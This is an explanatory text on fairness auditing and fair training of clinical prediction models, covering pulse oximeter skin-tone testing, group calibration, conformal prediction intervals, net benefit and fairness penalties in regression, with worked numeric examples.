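The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a test of this kind for pulse oximeters. These devices shine light through a fingertip or another part of the body to estimate blood oxygen saturation as a percentage. Some are less accurate in people with dark skin, especially when saturation is low. A reading that is too high can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen.

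The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance of January 2025, asks manufacturers to test a new device on at least 150 healthy volunteers while lowering their oxygen in a laboratory. The manufacturer compares readings with blood samples, at least 20 times per person. At least a quarter of the volunteers should come from each of three bands of the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades. The proposed limits are:

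| Measure | True saturation 70% to 85% | True saturation above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in mean signed error between skin-tone bands | under 3.5 points | under 1.5 points |
| Difference in mean signed error over 100 points of measured skin colour at the sensor | under 3.5 points | under 1.5 points |

The root-mean-square error over all volunteers and saturations must also be below 3 points.

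The separate limits for low and high saturation make it harder for errors at one end of the scale to cancel errors at the other. The whole confidence interval must also fall within each limit. If volunteers' average errors vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing two bands of 50 people gives an interval of about 0.6 points either side of the measured gap. The device would then pass the limit of 1.5 if its measured gap was below 0.9. With only 10 people in each band, the measured gap would have to be below 0.1. A small sample therefore makes it harder for the device to pass, whereas in the ataxia study a small sample made it easier to find no difference.

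The same rule applies to overall accuracy. The news site Medical Brief reports that many devices that previously passed with an estimated error of about 2.5 to 3 points would fail once the confidence interval is taken into account.

The limit for low saturation still allows gaps large enough to affect treatment. Suppose a hospital gives oxygen to patients with a reading of 88% or less. Among patients with a true saturation of 85%, a device could read 85% on average in people with light skin and 88.4% in people with dark skin. The gap of 3.4 points is within the limit, but the average reading in people with dark skin would be too high for them to get oxygen. The test also uses healthy volunteers, while many hospital patients have poor circulation, which can make readings less accurate.

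In April 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. Experience with the FDA's voluntary 2013 advice on testing people with different skin tones is discouraging. According to a study described in the trade magazine Sleep Review, only 25% of the summaries that the FDA has published since 2016 when clearing devices contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have tested for differences without the summaries mentioning it.

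Errors that vary with oxygen saturation may also hide sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring based on oxygen readings identified about 20% fewer of the breathing events seen in airflow measurements in Black participants than in white ones. Such scoring counts falls in saturation. A constant error would cancel out, since it affects the readings before and after a fall equally, but an overestimate that grows as saturation drops would make the fall look smaller. If a device reads 95% correctly but shows 92% when the true value is 91%, a fall of 4 points looks like a fall of 3 and may no longer count as an event. An error of 1 point in people with dark skin, with none in people with light skin, would be within the proposed limit of 1.5.

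## Do calibration and clinical benefit give a better test?

A doctor who sees a predicted severity of 60 needs to know how ill patients with that prediction usually are, and whether the answer is the same in every group. Calibration within groups checks this at each predicted value, whereas the mean signed error averages over all of a group's predictions. A model is calibrated within groups if, in every group, patients with a prediction of 60 have an average true severity of 60, and likewise for every other value. But accurate predictions help patients only if they lead to better care, so some researchers also judge a model by the benefit of the decisions it supports.

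### Checking calibration group by group

The usual check is a plot with each patient's prediction on the horizontal axis and the true value on the vertical axis. An auditor draws it separately for each group and fits a line:

true value = intercept + slope × prediction

If the model is calibrated, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. The three prediction rules from the blood marker example give these lines:

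| | Intercept, group A | Intercept, group B | Slope, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction for each group | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Common rule | +2 | −2 | 1 |
| Raw marker | 20 | 16 | 0.6 |

The common rule's intercepts reflect its underestimates in group A and overestimates in group B, and its slope of 1 shows that these errors are the same at every level. The raw marker's slope is below 1, which means that its predictions are too spread out, a fault that the mean signed error does not detect. Its intercepts of 20 and 16 are hard to interpret because they describe patients with a marker of zero, and hardly any exist. The lines are easier to interpret at a relevant value, such as a marker of 50, where true severity averages 50 in group A and 46 in group B.

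If we swap the axes and regress the prediction on the true value, we measure separation instead of calibration. Even for the best group-specific rule, the slope is 0.6 and the groups' intercepts differ by 4 points. A calibrated model can't avoid this separation gap when one group is sicker and the prediction is imperfect.

A straight line can also miss an error confined to part of the prediction range. This happens with the model that is exact for everyone except the severely ill patients in group B, for whom it always predicts 70. The fitted line for group B has a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of −1.4, which looks nearly perfect, but the group's patients with a prediction of about 70 have an average severity of 81. A smooth curve through the points would show this error. Matos and colleagues recommend a calibration plot for each group alongside any single-number measure of calibration,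 partly because some popular measures treat overestimates and underestimates alike and depend on how the researcher bins the patients.

Treatment can also make a correct forecast look wrong by changing the outcome. Suppose a model correctly forecasts a severity of 60 without treatment, and treatment lowers severity by 8 points. If 40% of such patients in group A and 80% in group B get treatment, their severity will average 56.8 and 53.6. The model then seems to overestimate severity in both groups, and by twice as much in group B. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, address this by estimating what would have happened without treatment. They combine a model of the outcome with a model of who gets treated, and the estimate is sound if either model is right. An estimate of a patient's present condition, such as an eGFR,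 does not have this problem if the clinic measures the true value at the same time.

Neher and Wolfson also search for miscalibrated groups that nobody named in advance. Their method repeatedly splits patients by whichever characteristic best separates those whose risk the model overestimates from those whose risk it underestimates. Across six models that predict death after a heart attack, the recurring characteristics were age, sex, blood pressure and a grade of heart failure. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed some of these characteristics.

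### Calibration where treatment changes

Miscalibration is most harmful near a decision threshold. American guidelines advise doctors to consider cholesterol-lowering statins for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and more intensive treatment above 20%. If people with a predicted risk of 7.5% really have a risk of 10%, doctors who follow the guideline are in effect using a threshold of 10%.

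Researchers checked for such shifts in risk equations refitted to six cohorts with 25,619 people. At the 7.5% threshold, their model overestimated risk by 1.2 percentage points overall. Recalibrating it separately for Black women, Black men, other women, and other men reduced the error in each group and brought the overall error close to zero. At the 20% threshold, recalibration increased the error for some groups. For Black men, an overestimate of 3.3 points became an underestimate of 7.1, although the 95% interval ran from an underestimate of 19.6 to an overestimate of 0.8. Few people have a predicted risk that high, and only 2,562 people were available for recalibration. Correcting each group separately can therefore add error when the group is small.

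Recalibration also made the groups' miss rates differ more at the 7.5% risk threshold. A version of the model trained to equalize error rates was badly miscalibrated. People with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%.

The same check works for a regression model. A laboratory could compare measured GFR between groups among patients whose estimated GFR is near 60. If the median errors that Inker and colleagues found for the race-free 2021 equation also apply to these patients, measured GFR would be about 64 in Black patients and 56 in others, so the laboratory would be flagging the two groups at different levels of actual kidney function.

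### Same prediction, different chance of illness

A model can be calibrated at every value and still leave out something the doctor needs. Suppose two patients have a predicted severity of 45, and the clinic counts a true severity of 50 or more as ill. True values average 45 among such patients in both groups, but they are more scattered in group B. If they follow a bell curve, the chance of illness is the area above 50:

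| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted severity | 45 | 45 |
| Standard deviation of true values around it | 5 | 15 |
| Distance to the threshold, in standard deviations | 1 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a true severity of 50 or more | 16% | 37% |

If the clinic offers treatment whenever the chance of illness is at least 20%, it should start treating at a predicted severity score of 45.8 in group A and 37.4 in group B. A single cut-off score would apply a different risk threshold to each group, even though the score is calibrated in both.

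Whether the scatter matters depends on how the benefit of treatment changes with severity. Suppose treating a patient gains one unit for each point of true severity above 50 and loses one unit for each point below. The average value of treating patients with a prediction of 45 is then 45 − 50 = −5 in both groups, however much their true severity varies. A calibrated average is enough when benefit rises by the same amount with each point of severity. If benefit jumps at a threshold, the doctor also needs to know how uncertain the prediction is.

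### Intervals with equal coverage

One way to convey uncertainty is to report a range, such as "between 37 and 53", that contains the true value for 90% of patients. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *With Malice Towards None*, propose that this share, called coverage, should be the same in every group. Their approach builds on conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into intervals. In its simplest form it works like this:

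1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Calculate the absolute error of each prediction for patients held back from the fitting.
3. In each group, find the error that 90% of the held-back patients do not exceed, with a small upward adjustment for sample size.
4. Give each new patient an interval of the prediction plus or minus their group's figure.

The guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution of errors, provided that new patients resemble the held-back ones. If step 3 pools the groups, the guarantee applies to patients overall but not to each group. Suppose the groups are the same size and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points in group A and 15 in group B. A pooled interval then extends about 19 points either side of the prediction, and covers nearly everyone in group A but only 80% of group B. Separate intervals, extending 8 points either side for group A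 and 25 for group B, cover 90% of each group.

The case study in *With Malice Towards None* uses the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white people after exclusions. The model predicts use of care, such as visits to doctors and hospitals, rather than spending. Ordinary conformal intervals covered the two groups unequally. Fitting one model to everybody gave shorter intervals than fitting a separate model to each group, presumably because each group's predictions benefited from the other's data.

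A hospital that doesn't record race can't calculate separate intervals for each racial group. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses this case using data from the same survey. Its method aims for adequate coverage in the worst-covered group without using the group label. Intervals based on data from white people alone roughly reached that target but were extremely wide, while the new method reached it with narrower intervals.

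Equal coverage is also an average over a whole group, so the intervals could contain the true value for 95% of mildly ill patients but far fewer of the severely ill. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) aims for the intended coverage among people with the same prediction, and calibrates the predictions in the same procedure. It does this by merging neighbouring predictions into segments of at least 20 people.

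Predictions with equal coverage can still differ in how useful they are. For a prediction of 45, the interval runs from 37 to 53 in group A and from 20 to 70 in group B. Both intervals have the promised coverage, but group B's is too wide to be much help to a doctor choosing a treatment. An audit should therefore report the width of the intervals as well as their coverage.

### Choosing a threshold from benefits and harms

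*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues for separating prediction from decision. Under this approach, developers aim for a calibrated model that predicts well for each group. The treatment threshold is then chosen by weighing the benefits and harms of treatment, not to equalise rates between groups.

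Suppose that treating an ill patient does four times as much good as treating a healthy patient does harm. Treatment is worthwhile once the chance of illness reaches:

threshold chance = harm / (harm + benefit) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

If the predicted probabilities are calibrated in every group, and treatment has the same benefits and harms in each, 20% is the best threshold for all groups.

Net benefit measures how well the resulting decisions turn out. It counts the ill patients who get treatment and subtracts a penalty for each healthy patient who does:

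net benefit = ill patients treated / n − (healthy patients treated / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients in the group and t is the threshold chance. With t = 20%, the penalty is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. The invented clinic's original results, per 100 patients, give:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 32 − 6 × 0.25 = 30.5 | 14 − 8 × 0.25 = 12 |
| Treat everyone | 40 − 60 × 0.25 = 25 | 20 − 80 × 0.25 = 0 |
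| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |
| Treat exactly the ill patients | 40 | 20 |

A net benefit of 30.5 is equivalent to treating 30.5 ill patients and no healthy ones. Group A's net benefit is far higher than group B's, but group A also has twice as many ill patients. Group B gains more from the model, which adds 12 to the net benefit of the best policy without a model, compared with 5.5 in group A. However, group B achieves only 60% of the net benefit possible with perfect decisions, while group A achieves 76%. Because net benefit depends on how common the illness is, equal net benefit across groups is not a sensible target. It is more informative to ask whether each group does better with the model than without it, and how much further its net benefit could rise.

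### Statins and net benefit

Pfohl and colleagues tested their argument on models of ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, using American insurance claims for patients aged 40 to 75. They assumed that a statin lowers everyone's risk by 27.5%. For a patient with a 7.5% risk, that is a reduction of about 2 percentage points. A doctor who prescribes statins at a risk of 7.5% or above therefore implicitly treats the drug's drawbacks as equal to a 2-point increase in risk. By that standard, a patient with a 15% risk gets twice as much benefit as harm, because the statin lowers their risk by about 4 points.

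They compared a model trained in the ordinary way on everyone with models trained separately for each group, models penalised for performing unequally, and models trained to do their best for the worst-served group. At thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, no alternative consistently gave more net benefit. Some did slightly better for particular groups, but only because they were better calibrated near the threshold. Once Pfohl and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold to correct for miscalibration, no alternative beat the ordinary model in any group. (A strong penalty for unequal error rates lowered net benefit in all of them.)

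The ordinary model would still fail equal opportunity. It identified the largest share of future cases among Black patients and the smallest among Asian patients. The share of healthy people it wrongly flagged was also highest among Black patients and lowest among Asian patients. This order matches how often each group had heart attacks and strokes. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that statistical parity and equalised odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity, are likely to mislead when the outcome is more common in one group.

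The result supports checking calibration more than trusting ordinary training, because the ordinary model modestly overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group. It also assumes that diagnoses are equally reliable in all groups, that the statin works equally well in all of them, and that nothing limits how many people get it. The last assumption is reasonable for a cheap drug, but a clinic with 50 places can't choose its threshold freely.

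### Judging algorithms by their consequences

Sharad Goel's research group at Harvard has made a broader version of this case. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues review seven disputed medical algorithms and argue for consequentialism, the view that an algorithm's fairness depends on how it affects people's lives, not on its inputs or error rates.

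Their main case is screening for lung cancer. A scan can find a cancer early, but it can also lead to needless biopsies. For one widely used risk model, researchers recommend a scan at an estimated risk of 2% or more. Coots and colleagues applied that model to people from a large American screening trial and then worked out which thresholds would equalise the groups:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
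|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at or above a risk of 2% | 62% | 74% | 36% | 35% |
| Share of people with cancer who fall below 2% | 13% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
| Threshold that screens 62% of each group | 2% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Threshold that misses about 15% of cancers in each group | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Statistical parity would deny scans to Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.6%, who can expect to benefit, and offer scans to Hispanic and Asian people who can expect more harm than good. Equal opportunity would have much the same effect. Both measures raise the risk threshold for Black people, the group with the highest risk.

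The argument is convincing if the risk estimates are right in every group and a scan's benefits and harms balance at 2% risk for everyone. The table can't establish either. The trial's participants were mostly White, so the miss rates for Hispanic and Asian people are based on few cancers. A miss rate of 44% could also mean that the model underestimates risk in Hispanic people, which would be a good reason to screen more of them. A calibration plot for each group would help show whether it does.

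In another case, the kidney equation, Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want to share transplants more equally between groups, even if that somewhat disadvantages patients with worse kidneys. But they want policymakers to make that choice openly. Deliberately underestimating eGFR for Black patients would move them up the transplant list, but it would also lead to diagnoses and treatment they don't need.

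A serious calibration error can also have only minor consequences. Coots and colleagues trained two simple diabetes models on about 18,000 Americans, one with race as an input and one without. The model without race clearly underestimated risk in Asian people and overestimated it in White people. Yet at the 1.5% risk threshold for screening, both models led to the same recommendation for 94% of people, and including race raised the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. Most people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where screening makes little difference.

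The result is similar for the severity score. Suppose again that treatment gains one unit for each point of severity above 50 and loses one for each point below, and that the clinic treats everyone with a prediction of 50 or more. The best group-specific predictions yield 4.64 units per patient in group A and 1.25 in group B. The common rule, which is off by 2 points at every level in both groups, yields 4.57 and 1.20. The loss is about 1.5% in group A and 4% in group B.

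These small losses apply to a single yes-or-no decision. When a doctor uses a predicted number to set a drug dose, the whole error affects the dose for every patient, including those far from any threshold. Calibration therefore matters more for an eGFR, which doctors use to set doses, than for a model used only to decide who gets a blood test.

### How reviewers rate the measures

The fullest assessment of fairness measures for clinical models is the review by Matos and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026. They took 63 measures from 42 publications and rated each as "recommended if" certain conditions hold, "use with caution" or "inadvisable":

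| Measure | Rating | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Use with caution | Risk must not differ between groups, and the threshold must be appropriate |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Report it together with the gap in false positives |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine the two error rates |
| Calibration measures | Use with caution | Add a plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
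| Equal ranking performance (AUROC) | Recommended if | Paired with a measure of calibration |
| Net benefit by group | Recommended if | There is a clear clinical rationale |

Many clinical uses do not meet the condition for statistical parity. The condition for equal opportunity involves healthy patients, whom equal opportunity itself ignores. Of the 63 measures, 33 depend on a decision threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason.

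Of the 63 measures, only net benefit by group assessed clinical utility. Matos and colleagues illustrate it with models by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues that predicted type 2 diabetes within five years for 477,558 people in the UK Biobank. The models were meant to help doctors refer patients to lifestyle programmes. At a threshold of 15%, including ethnicity as an input raised net benefit for Asian and Black people. Matos and colleagues say the measure still needs more testing, so their recommendation rests more on its logic than on its track record. All the ratings are qualitative judgements.

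The review offers little direct help with continuous outcomes because it concerns the probabilities of events. The one rated measure named for regression compares only the groups' average predictions, and it gets the same rating as statistical parity for much the same reason. Among the other measures, the comparison of each group's average predicted risk with its actual rate of illness carries over as the mean signed error. AUROC does not carry over, because it needs people who had an event and people who did not. Net benefit needs either a threshold for illness or, as in the severity example, a value for treatment at each level of severity.

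### Disputed values and uninformative predictions

Net benefit requires someone to decide how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable to treat one ill patient. Coots and colleagues concede that agreeing on this is hard, and the answer can change which group a model serves. Suppose the clinic decides that treating one ill patient is worth ten unnecessary treatments instead of four. Per 100 patients, the results become:

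| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 31.4 | 13.2 |
| Treat everyone | 34 | 12 |

Group A would now be better off if the clinic ignored the model and treated everyone, while group B still benefits from the model. A decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, shows where such reversals happen. People who disagree about the exact weight may still reach the same conclusion across the whole plausible range.

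Anderson and colleagues raise a different objection. Net benefit adds up gains and losses, so it can't represent the preferences of a patient who would give up some average benefit to avoid a small chance of a disastrous outcome. Their decision tree allows for such preferences, but it needs a value for every possible outcome, which gives people more to disagree about.

Calibration has the opposite weakness, because a model can satisfy it without distinguishing between patients in a group. A model that predicts 40 for everyone in group B, the group's average, is calibrated. With a treatment threshold of 50, nobody in the group gets treated, although a quarter of them are ill. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that calibration does not account for the benefit a better-fitting model could have delivered.

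Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. If the model explains 60% of the variation in severity within group B, its decisions are worth 1.25 units per patient on the scale where benefit rises with severity. A model that explains only 20% can be just as well calibrated, with the same slope, intercept and mean signed error, but its decisions are worth only 0.20 units per patient. Changing the threshold can't make up the difference. Group B needs more informative predictions, which may require another blood test or more group B patients in the training data.

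## Can a regression model be trained to be fairer, and at what cost?

Ordinary training picks the model with the smallest average error over all patients. If group B makes up a fifth of the data, its errors get only a fifth of the weight, so the chosen model can predict poorly for group B. Developers can change this by adding a fairness requirement to the objective, the quantity that training minimises. The results depend on the requirement's exact formula, because training makes whatever changes lower the objective most, even if they help nobody.

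### Penalising the gap in average error

One option is to add a penalty for the mean signed error gap, the difference between the groups' average errors:

average squared error + λ × (mean signed error gap)²

The developer chooses the penalty weight λ, which sets how much accuracy can be lost to shrink the gap in average error between groups. If group membership is one of the inputs, an ordinary linear regression already has an average error of zero in each group of its training data, so the penalty changes nothing. The penalty matters when policy or missing records keep group membership out of the model.

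The optimiser then has to close the gap through the other inputs. Suppose a linear model sees only the blood marker from the earlier example, with equal numbers of patients in groups A and B. Severity and the marker both average 10 points higher in group A, so the gap is 10 × (1 − the marker's weight), and the optimiser shrinks it by raising that weight:

| λ | Weight on the marker | Gap in average error | Root-mean-square error, both groups |
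|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0 | 12.2 |

A small fairness penalty barely increases the model's error here. Closing the gap completely turns the model into the raw marker, whose typical error is 26% larger than the ordinary model's in both groups.

### Capping each group's loss

Agarwal and colleagues propose a different requirement, which they call bounded group loss:

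minimise the average loss over all patients, subject to: average loss in each group ≤ the cap

The loss can be the squared error or another measure of how wrong a prediction is. The optimiser enforces the caps by changing how much each group counts:

1. Fit the model to all patients.
2. Compare each group's average loss with its cap.
3. Give more weight to patients in groups above their cap, and refit.
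4. Repeat until the weights settle, or report that no model can meet the caps.

The final predictor picks one of the fitted models at random for each prediction, so two identical patients could get different scores. If the loss is squared error, a clinic can avoid this by averaging the models' predictions, which never increases any group's loss.

Worst-group training drops the fixed cap and minimises the highest loss in any group:

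minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

This amounts to lowering a shared cap until no model can meet a lower one.

Suppose 80% of patients are in group A, and the model cannot see who they are. For any given marker value, the best prediction is 10 points lower in group B than in group A. Even the best predictions would have an average squared error of 90 in each group, and a shared prediction adds to that:

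| Training | Weight on group B | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 94 | 154 | 106 |
| Cap of 126 for each group | 40% | 106 | 126 | 110 |
| Worst-group | 50% | 115 | 115 | 115 |

Both alternatives shift the shared prediction so that it fits group B better and group A somewhat worse. The gap penalty could not do this, because shifting every prediction by the same amount doesn't change the difference between the groups' average errors.

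Agarwal and colleagues prove that their procedure nearly meets the caps on new data, but they ran experiments only on statistical parity and did not test how capping works in practice.

### Paying insurers for people with mental illness

The most detailed test of fair training on a continuous health outcome used health care spending as the outcome. In many US insurance markets, a formula predicts each member's spending from age, sex and diagnoses, and insurers with sicker members receive more money. If the formula underpredicts a group's spending, insurers lose money on its members and have a reason to design plans that deter them from enrolling. In *Fair regression for health care spending*, Zink and Rose (2020) looked for a formula that would not underpay insurers for people with mental health and substance use disorders.

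Zink and Rose drew a random sample of 100,000 people aged 21 to 63 from a database of private insurance claims. The models used age, sex and 62 categories of diagnosis from 2015 to predict total spending in 2016. People with a mental health or substance use disorder made up 13.8% of the sample and cost $11,520 on average, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. Because of this difference, they rejected equal predictions as a goal and compared errors instead.

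They tested ordinary least squares and five alternatives:

- **Average constraint:** the group's average prediction must equal its average spending.
- **Weighted average constraint:** the group's average prediction must lie a chosen part of the way between its average spending and the ordinary model's prediction.
- **Covariance constraint:** the covariance between group membership and the shortfall in predictions must stay below a set share of its value in the ordinary model.
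- **Gap penalty:** the objective adds λ times the squared gap in average error, as in the formula above.
- **Net compensation penalty:** the objective adds λ times the group's average underpayment, without squaring it.

The results for the best setting of each method, tested on people left out of the fitting, were:

| Method | Average error, people with a disorder | Average error, everyone else | R² |
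|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | −$1,872 | +$293 | 12.9% |
| Gap penalty | −$1,208 | +$188 | 12.8% |
| Weighted average constraint | −$411 | +$62 | 12.6% |
| Net compensation penalty | −$232 | +$34 | 12.5% |
| Covariance constraint | −$46 | +$4 | 12.4% |
| Average constraint | −$46 | +$4 | 12.4% |

The two best methods removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R² by half a percentage point, or 4% of its value. They raised root-mean-square error by only about 0.3%, partly because individual spending is very hard to predict, so the correction is small next to the errors that all of these formulas make. A model that predicts well can lose more accuracy, as the blood marker example shows.

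An average error near zero also doesn't mean that the formula pays correctly for each person with a disorder. The diagnosis categories available to the formula identify such a disorder in only 2.6% of the sample, about a fifth of the people who have one. The constrained model raised the payments for these categories, including a 180% increase for schizophrenia. If the whole correction went to that fifth, the insurer would receive about $9,700 more for each of them and still lose money on the other four fifths.

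The ranking of the methods changed in simulations where the regression had the wrong form. The average and covariance constraints often lost too much overall fit, while the net compensation penalty did well. However, that penalty was very sensitive to λ. At λ = 10,000, the formula slightly underpaid for people with a disorder. At 20,000 and 30,000, it overpaid for them by a large amount, and R² fell to 11.9% and 9%, respectively.

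The overpayment follows from the formula. Once the group's average underpayment reaches zero, raising the group's predictions further makes the underpayment negative, which lowers the objective. A squared penalty would start to rise again beyond that point.

### Several groups at once, and a penalty with a sign

A model can be unfair to several groups, and correcting for one may hurt another. Nakamoto and colleagues give each group its own penalty weight. A random search tries many combinations of weights and keeps the one with the best combined score for accuracy and fairness. The developer decides how much accuracy and fairness each count toward that score.

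The kidney failure model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Its data cover 67,901 high-risk patients in American primary care, of whom 2,817 reached end-stage disease within the year. The penalties are meant to reduce differences in sensitivity between white patients and three other groups. Race and ethnicity are not inputs to the model.

| Version of the model | Overall sensitivity | Gap, Black patients | Gap, Hispanic non-white patients | Gap, Asian patients |
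|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38% | 6 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| Groups weighted by size | 39% | 0 | 0 | 10 points |
| Focus on the largest gap, lowest sensitivity | 27% | 4 points | 1 point | 2 points |

All three versions are 95% accurate, and Nakamoto and colleagues conclude that the version in the middle row is fairer with no appreciable loss of fit. The unchanged accuracy is weak support, since a model that flagged nobody would be right for 96% of these patients. The slight rise in sensitivity is better evidence. But the starting gaps are uncertain, because another table in the article lists the unpenalised model's sensitivity as 38% for both Black and white patients and 40% for Hispanic non-white patients, which would leave no gap to close for Black or Hispanic non-white patients. The figures for Asian patients are based on only 104 cases.

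The version for continuous outcomes is in an appendix, which gives objectives but no results. For a linear model or a neural network, the objective adds this term for each group g to the sum of squared errors:

λ_g × (average signed error in the reference group − average signed error in group g)

The term is positive when predictions are too low for group g relative to the reference group, so minimising it raises predictions for group g. As printed, the term is neither squared nor floored at zero, so it turns negative and lowers the objective if predictions become too high for group g. Minimising the objective can therefore favour an error gap in the opposite direction.

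Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, the average error is zero in both, and the model can shift each group's predictions separately. If e_A and e_B are the shifts, with A as the reference group, they add this to the objective:

100 × e_A² + 100 × e_B² + λ × (e_A − e_B)

With λ = 1,000, the minimum is at e_A = −5 and e_B = +5, so the penalty has created a 10-point gap in a model that had none.

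The search for good penalty weights would not reliably catch this. In the yes-or-no version, the search's fairness score treats any reversed gap as zero, so only the loss of accuracy counts against a penalty that is too strong. Squaring the gap would fix the formula. A floor at zero would also remove the reward, but it would not penalize a reversed gap.

Raising a group's predictions on the severity scale protects it from under-diagnosis, but raising its predicted eGFR would hide illness in the group that the penalty is meant to protect, because a higher eGFR indicates better kidney function. A developer who reused the penalty formula for eGFR would therefore have to reverse its sign.

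### Penalties in 25 clinical settings

Two favourable applications are too few to show what usually happens. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran a much broader test on models that predict the risk of an event. They used records from Stanford's hospitals, a national insurance claims database with about 8 million eligible patients, and an intensive care unit in Boston. The outcomes were death, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute (age, sex, or race and ethnicity).

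In each setting they trained neural networks with penalties for violating statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds. Each penalty compared either the groups' average predictions or their whole distributions of predictions, and they tested each penalty at ten strengths.

The penalties usually reduced the violation they targeted, but performance within groups almost always got worse. With few exceptions, stronger penalties for equal opportunity or equalised odds steadily worsened performance in every group, and they generally worsened calibration too. Statistical parity penalties had more varied effects. At one penalty strength, the Stanford readmission model ranked Black patients by risk slightly more accurately, with the area under the curve rising from 0.66 to 0.69. In another setting, a strong penalty for equal opportunity between the sexes increased the violation it was meant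 to reduce.

These results are a strong warning against the penalties tested, but they apply only partly to a penalty on average error. A perfect model has no gap in average error between groups, even though it can fail statistical parity. The unpenalised models in the study were also fairly well calibrated in each group, so a penalty on average error would have had little to correct. Pfohl and colleagues add that imposing fairness as a constraint instead of a penalty might have reduced performance less.

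### Equality by making predictions worse

A gap can close because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. It happened in the kidney study with one of the comparison methods, an existing algorithm with a fairness constraint. The algorithm reached a gap of zero for all three groups, but its sensitivity was 14%, compared with 38% for the model without any constraint. Nakamoto and colleagues rightly call this inappropriate.

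One of their own versions, which focuses on the largest gap, comes close to levelling down. It shrank the gap for Asian patients from 15 points to 2, but overall sensitivity fell from 38% to 27%. By a rough calculation from the reported gaps, sensitivity fell from 40% to 28% among white patients and from 34% to 24% among Black patients. Among Asian patients it rose by only about one point, or one patient in 104.

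Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why equalising groups so often means making a model worse for one of them. They imagine a screening model that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. A developer can flag more of the Black patients whose predictions are uncertain, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by removing flags from white patients, which finds no additional cancers. An optimiser that must equalise the groups while preserving accuracy will usually do both, because changing uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy less than changing more confident ones in a single group.

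They accept that levelling down can be justified for scarce goods, where one group's advantage comes at another's expense. But detecting cancer in one patient does not reduce the chance of detecting it in another. They therefore recommend a minimum standard for every group, such as a lowest acceptable sensitivity, instead of equality between groups.

Bounded group loss is a minimum standard of this kind, and it cannot level down if the optimiser finds the lowest overall loss within the caps. If another available model were better for group A and no worse for group B, it would also meet the caps and have a lower overall loss, so the optimiser would have chosen it. Group A can still lose accuracy, as in the example with a cap of 126, but only because group B gains from the same change.

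Harming the better-served group never improves a model's score in worst-group training either, but this training doesn't protect that group on its own. If no model can bring group B's loss below 200, all models with a loss of 200 in group B score the same, as long as their loss in group A is no higher than 200. The developer should then choose the one with the lowest overall loss.

The gap penalty can equalize the groups' average errors by making predictions less accurate for everyone. In the blood marker example, it raised the root-mean-square error from 9.7 to 12.2 in both groups, but the objective still improved because the average errors had become equal. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the predictions are used. Average error matters most for insurers because they are paid for thousands of people at once, but a patient whose drug dose depends on one prediction is exposed to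 the full error in that prediction.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *FairMT*, set out to avoid levelling down in regression with a penalty they call asymmetric error parity. It takes the group with the lowest average error as a reference and penalises only groups that do worse. As printed, however, the penalty equals:

(highest group error − lowest group error)²

The penalty also shrinks when the lowest error rises. Suppose two equal-sized groups, A and B, have average absolute errors of 6 and 10. Raising group A's error to 8 cuts the penalty from 16 to 4 and adds only 1 to the overall average error, so it lowers the training loss at any penalty weight above 1/12. Treating the lowest error as a fixed target during training would prevent this, but the definition doesn't include that step. In tests on facial expressions and toxic online comments, overall accuracy stayed close to that of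 an ordinary model. The main results report differences between groups instead of each group's error, so they don't show whether the best-served group lost accuracy.

### When more data is the better remedy

Changing the objective can only shift accuracy between groups, within the limits of the data. In the example with a shared prediction, group B's loss of 154 consists of 64 from the compromise with group A and 90 from variation that the marker cannot explain. Giving group B more weight reduces only the 64, so no weighting can meet a cap of 80. When no model can meet a group's cap, Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign that the developer needs more data on that group or more informative facts about its members.

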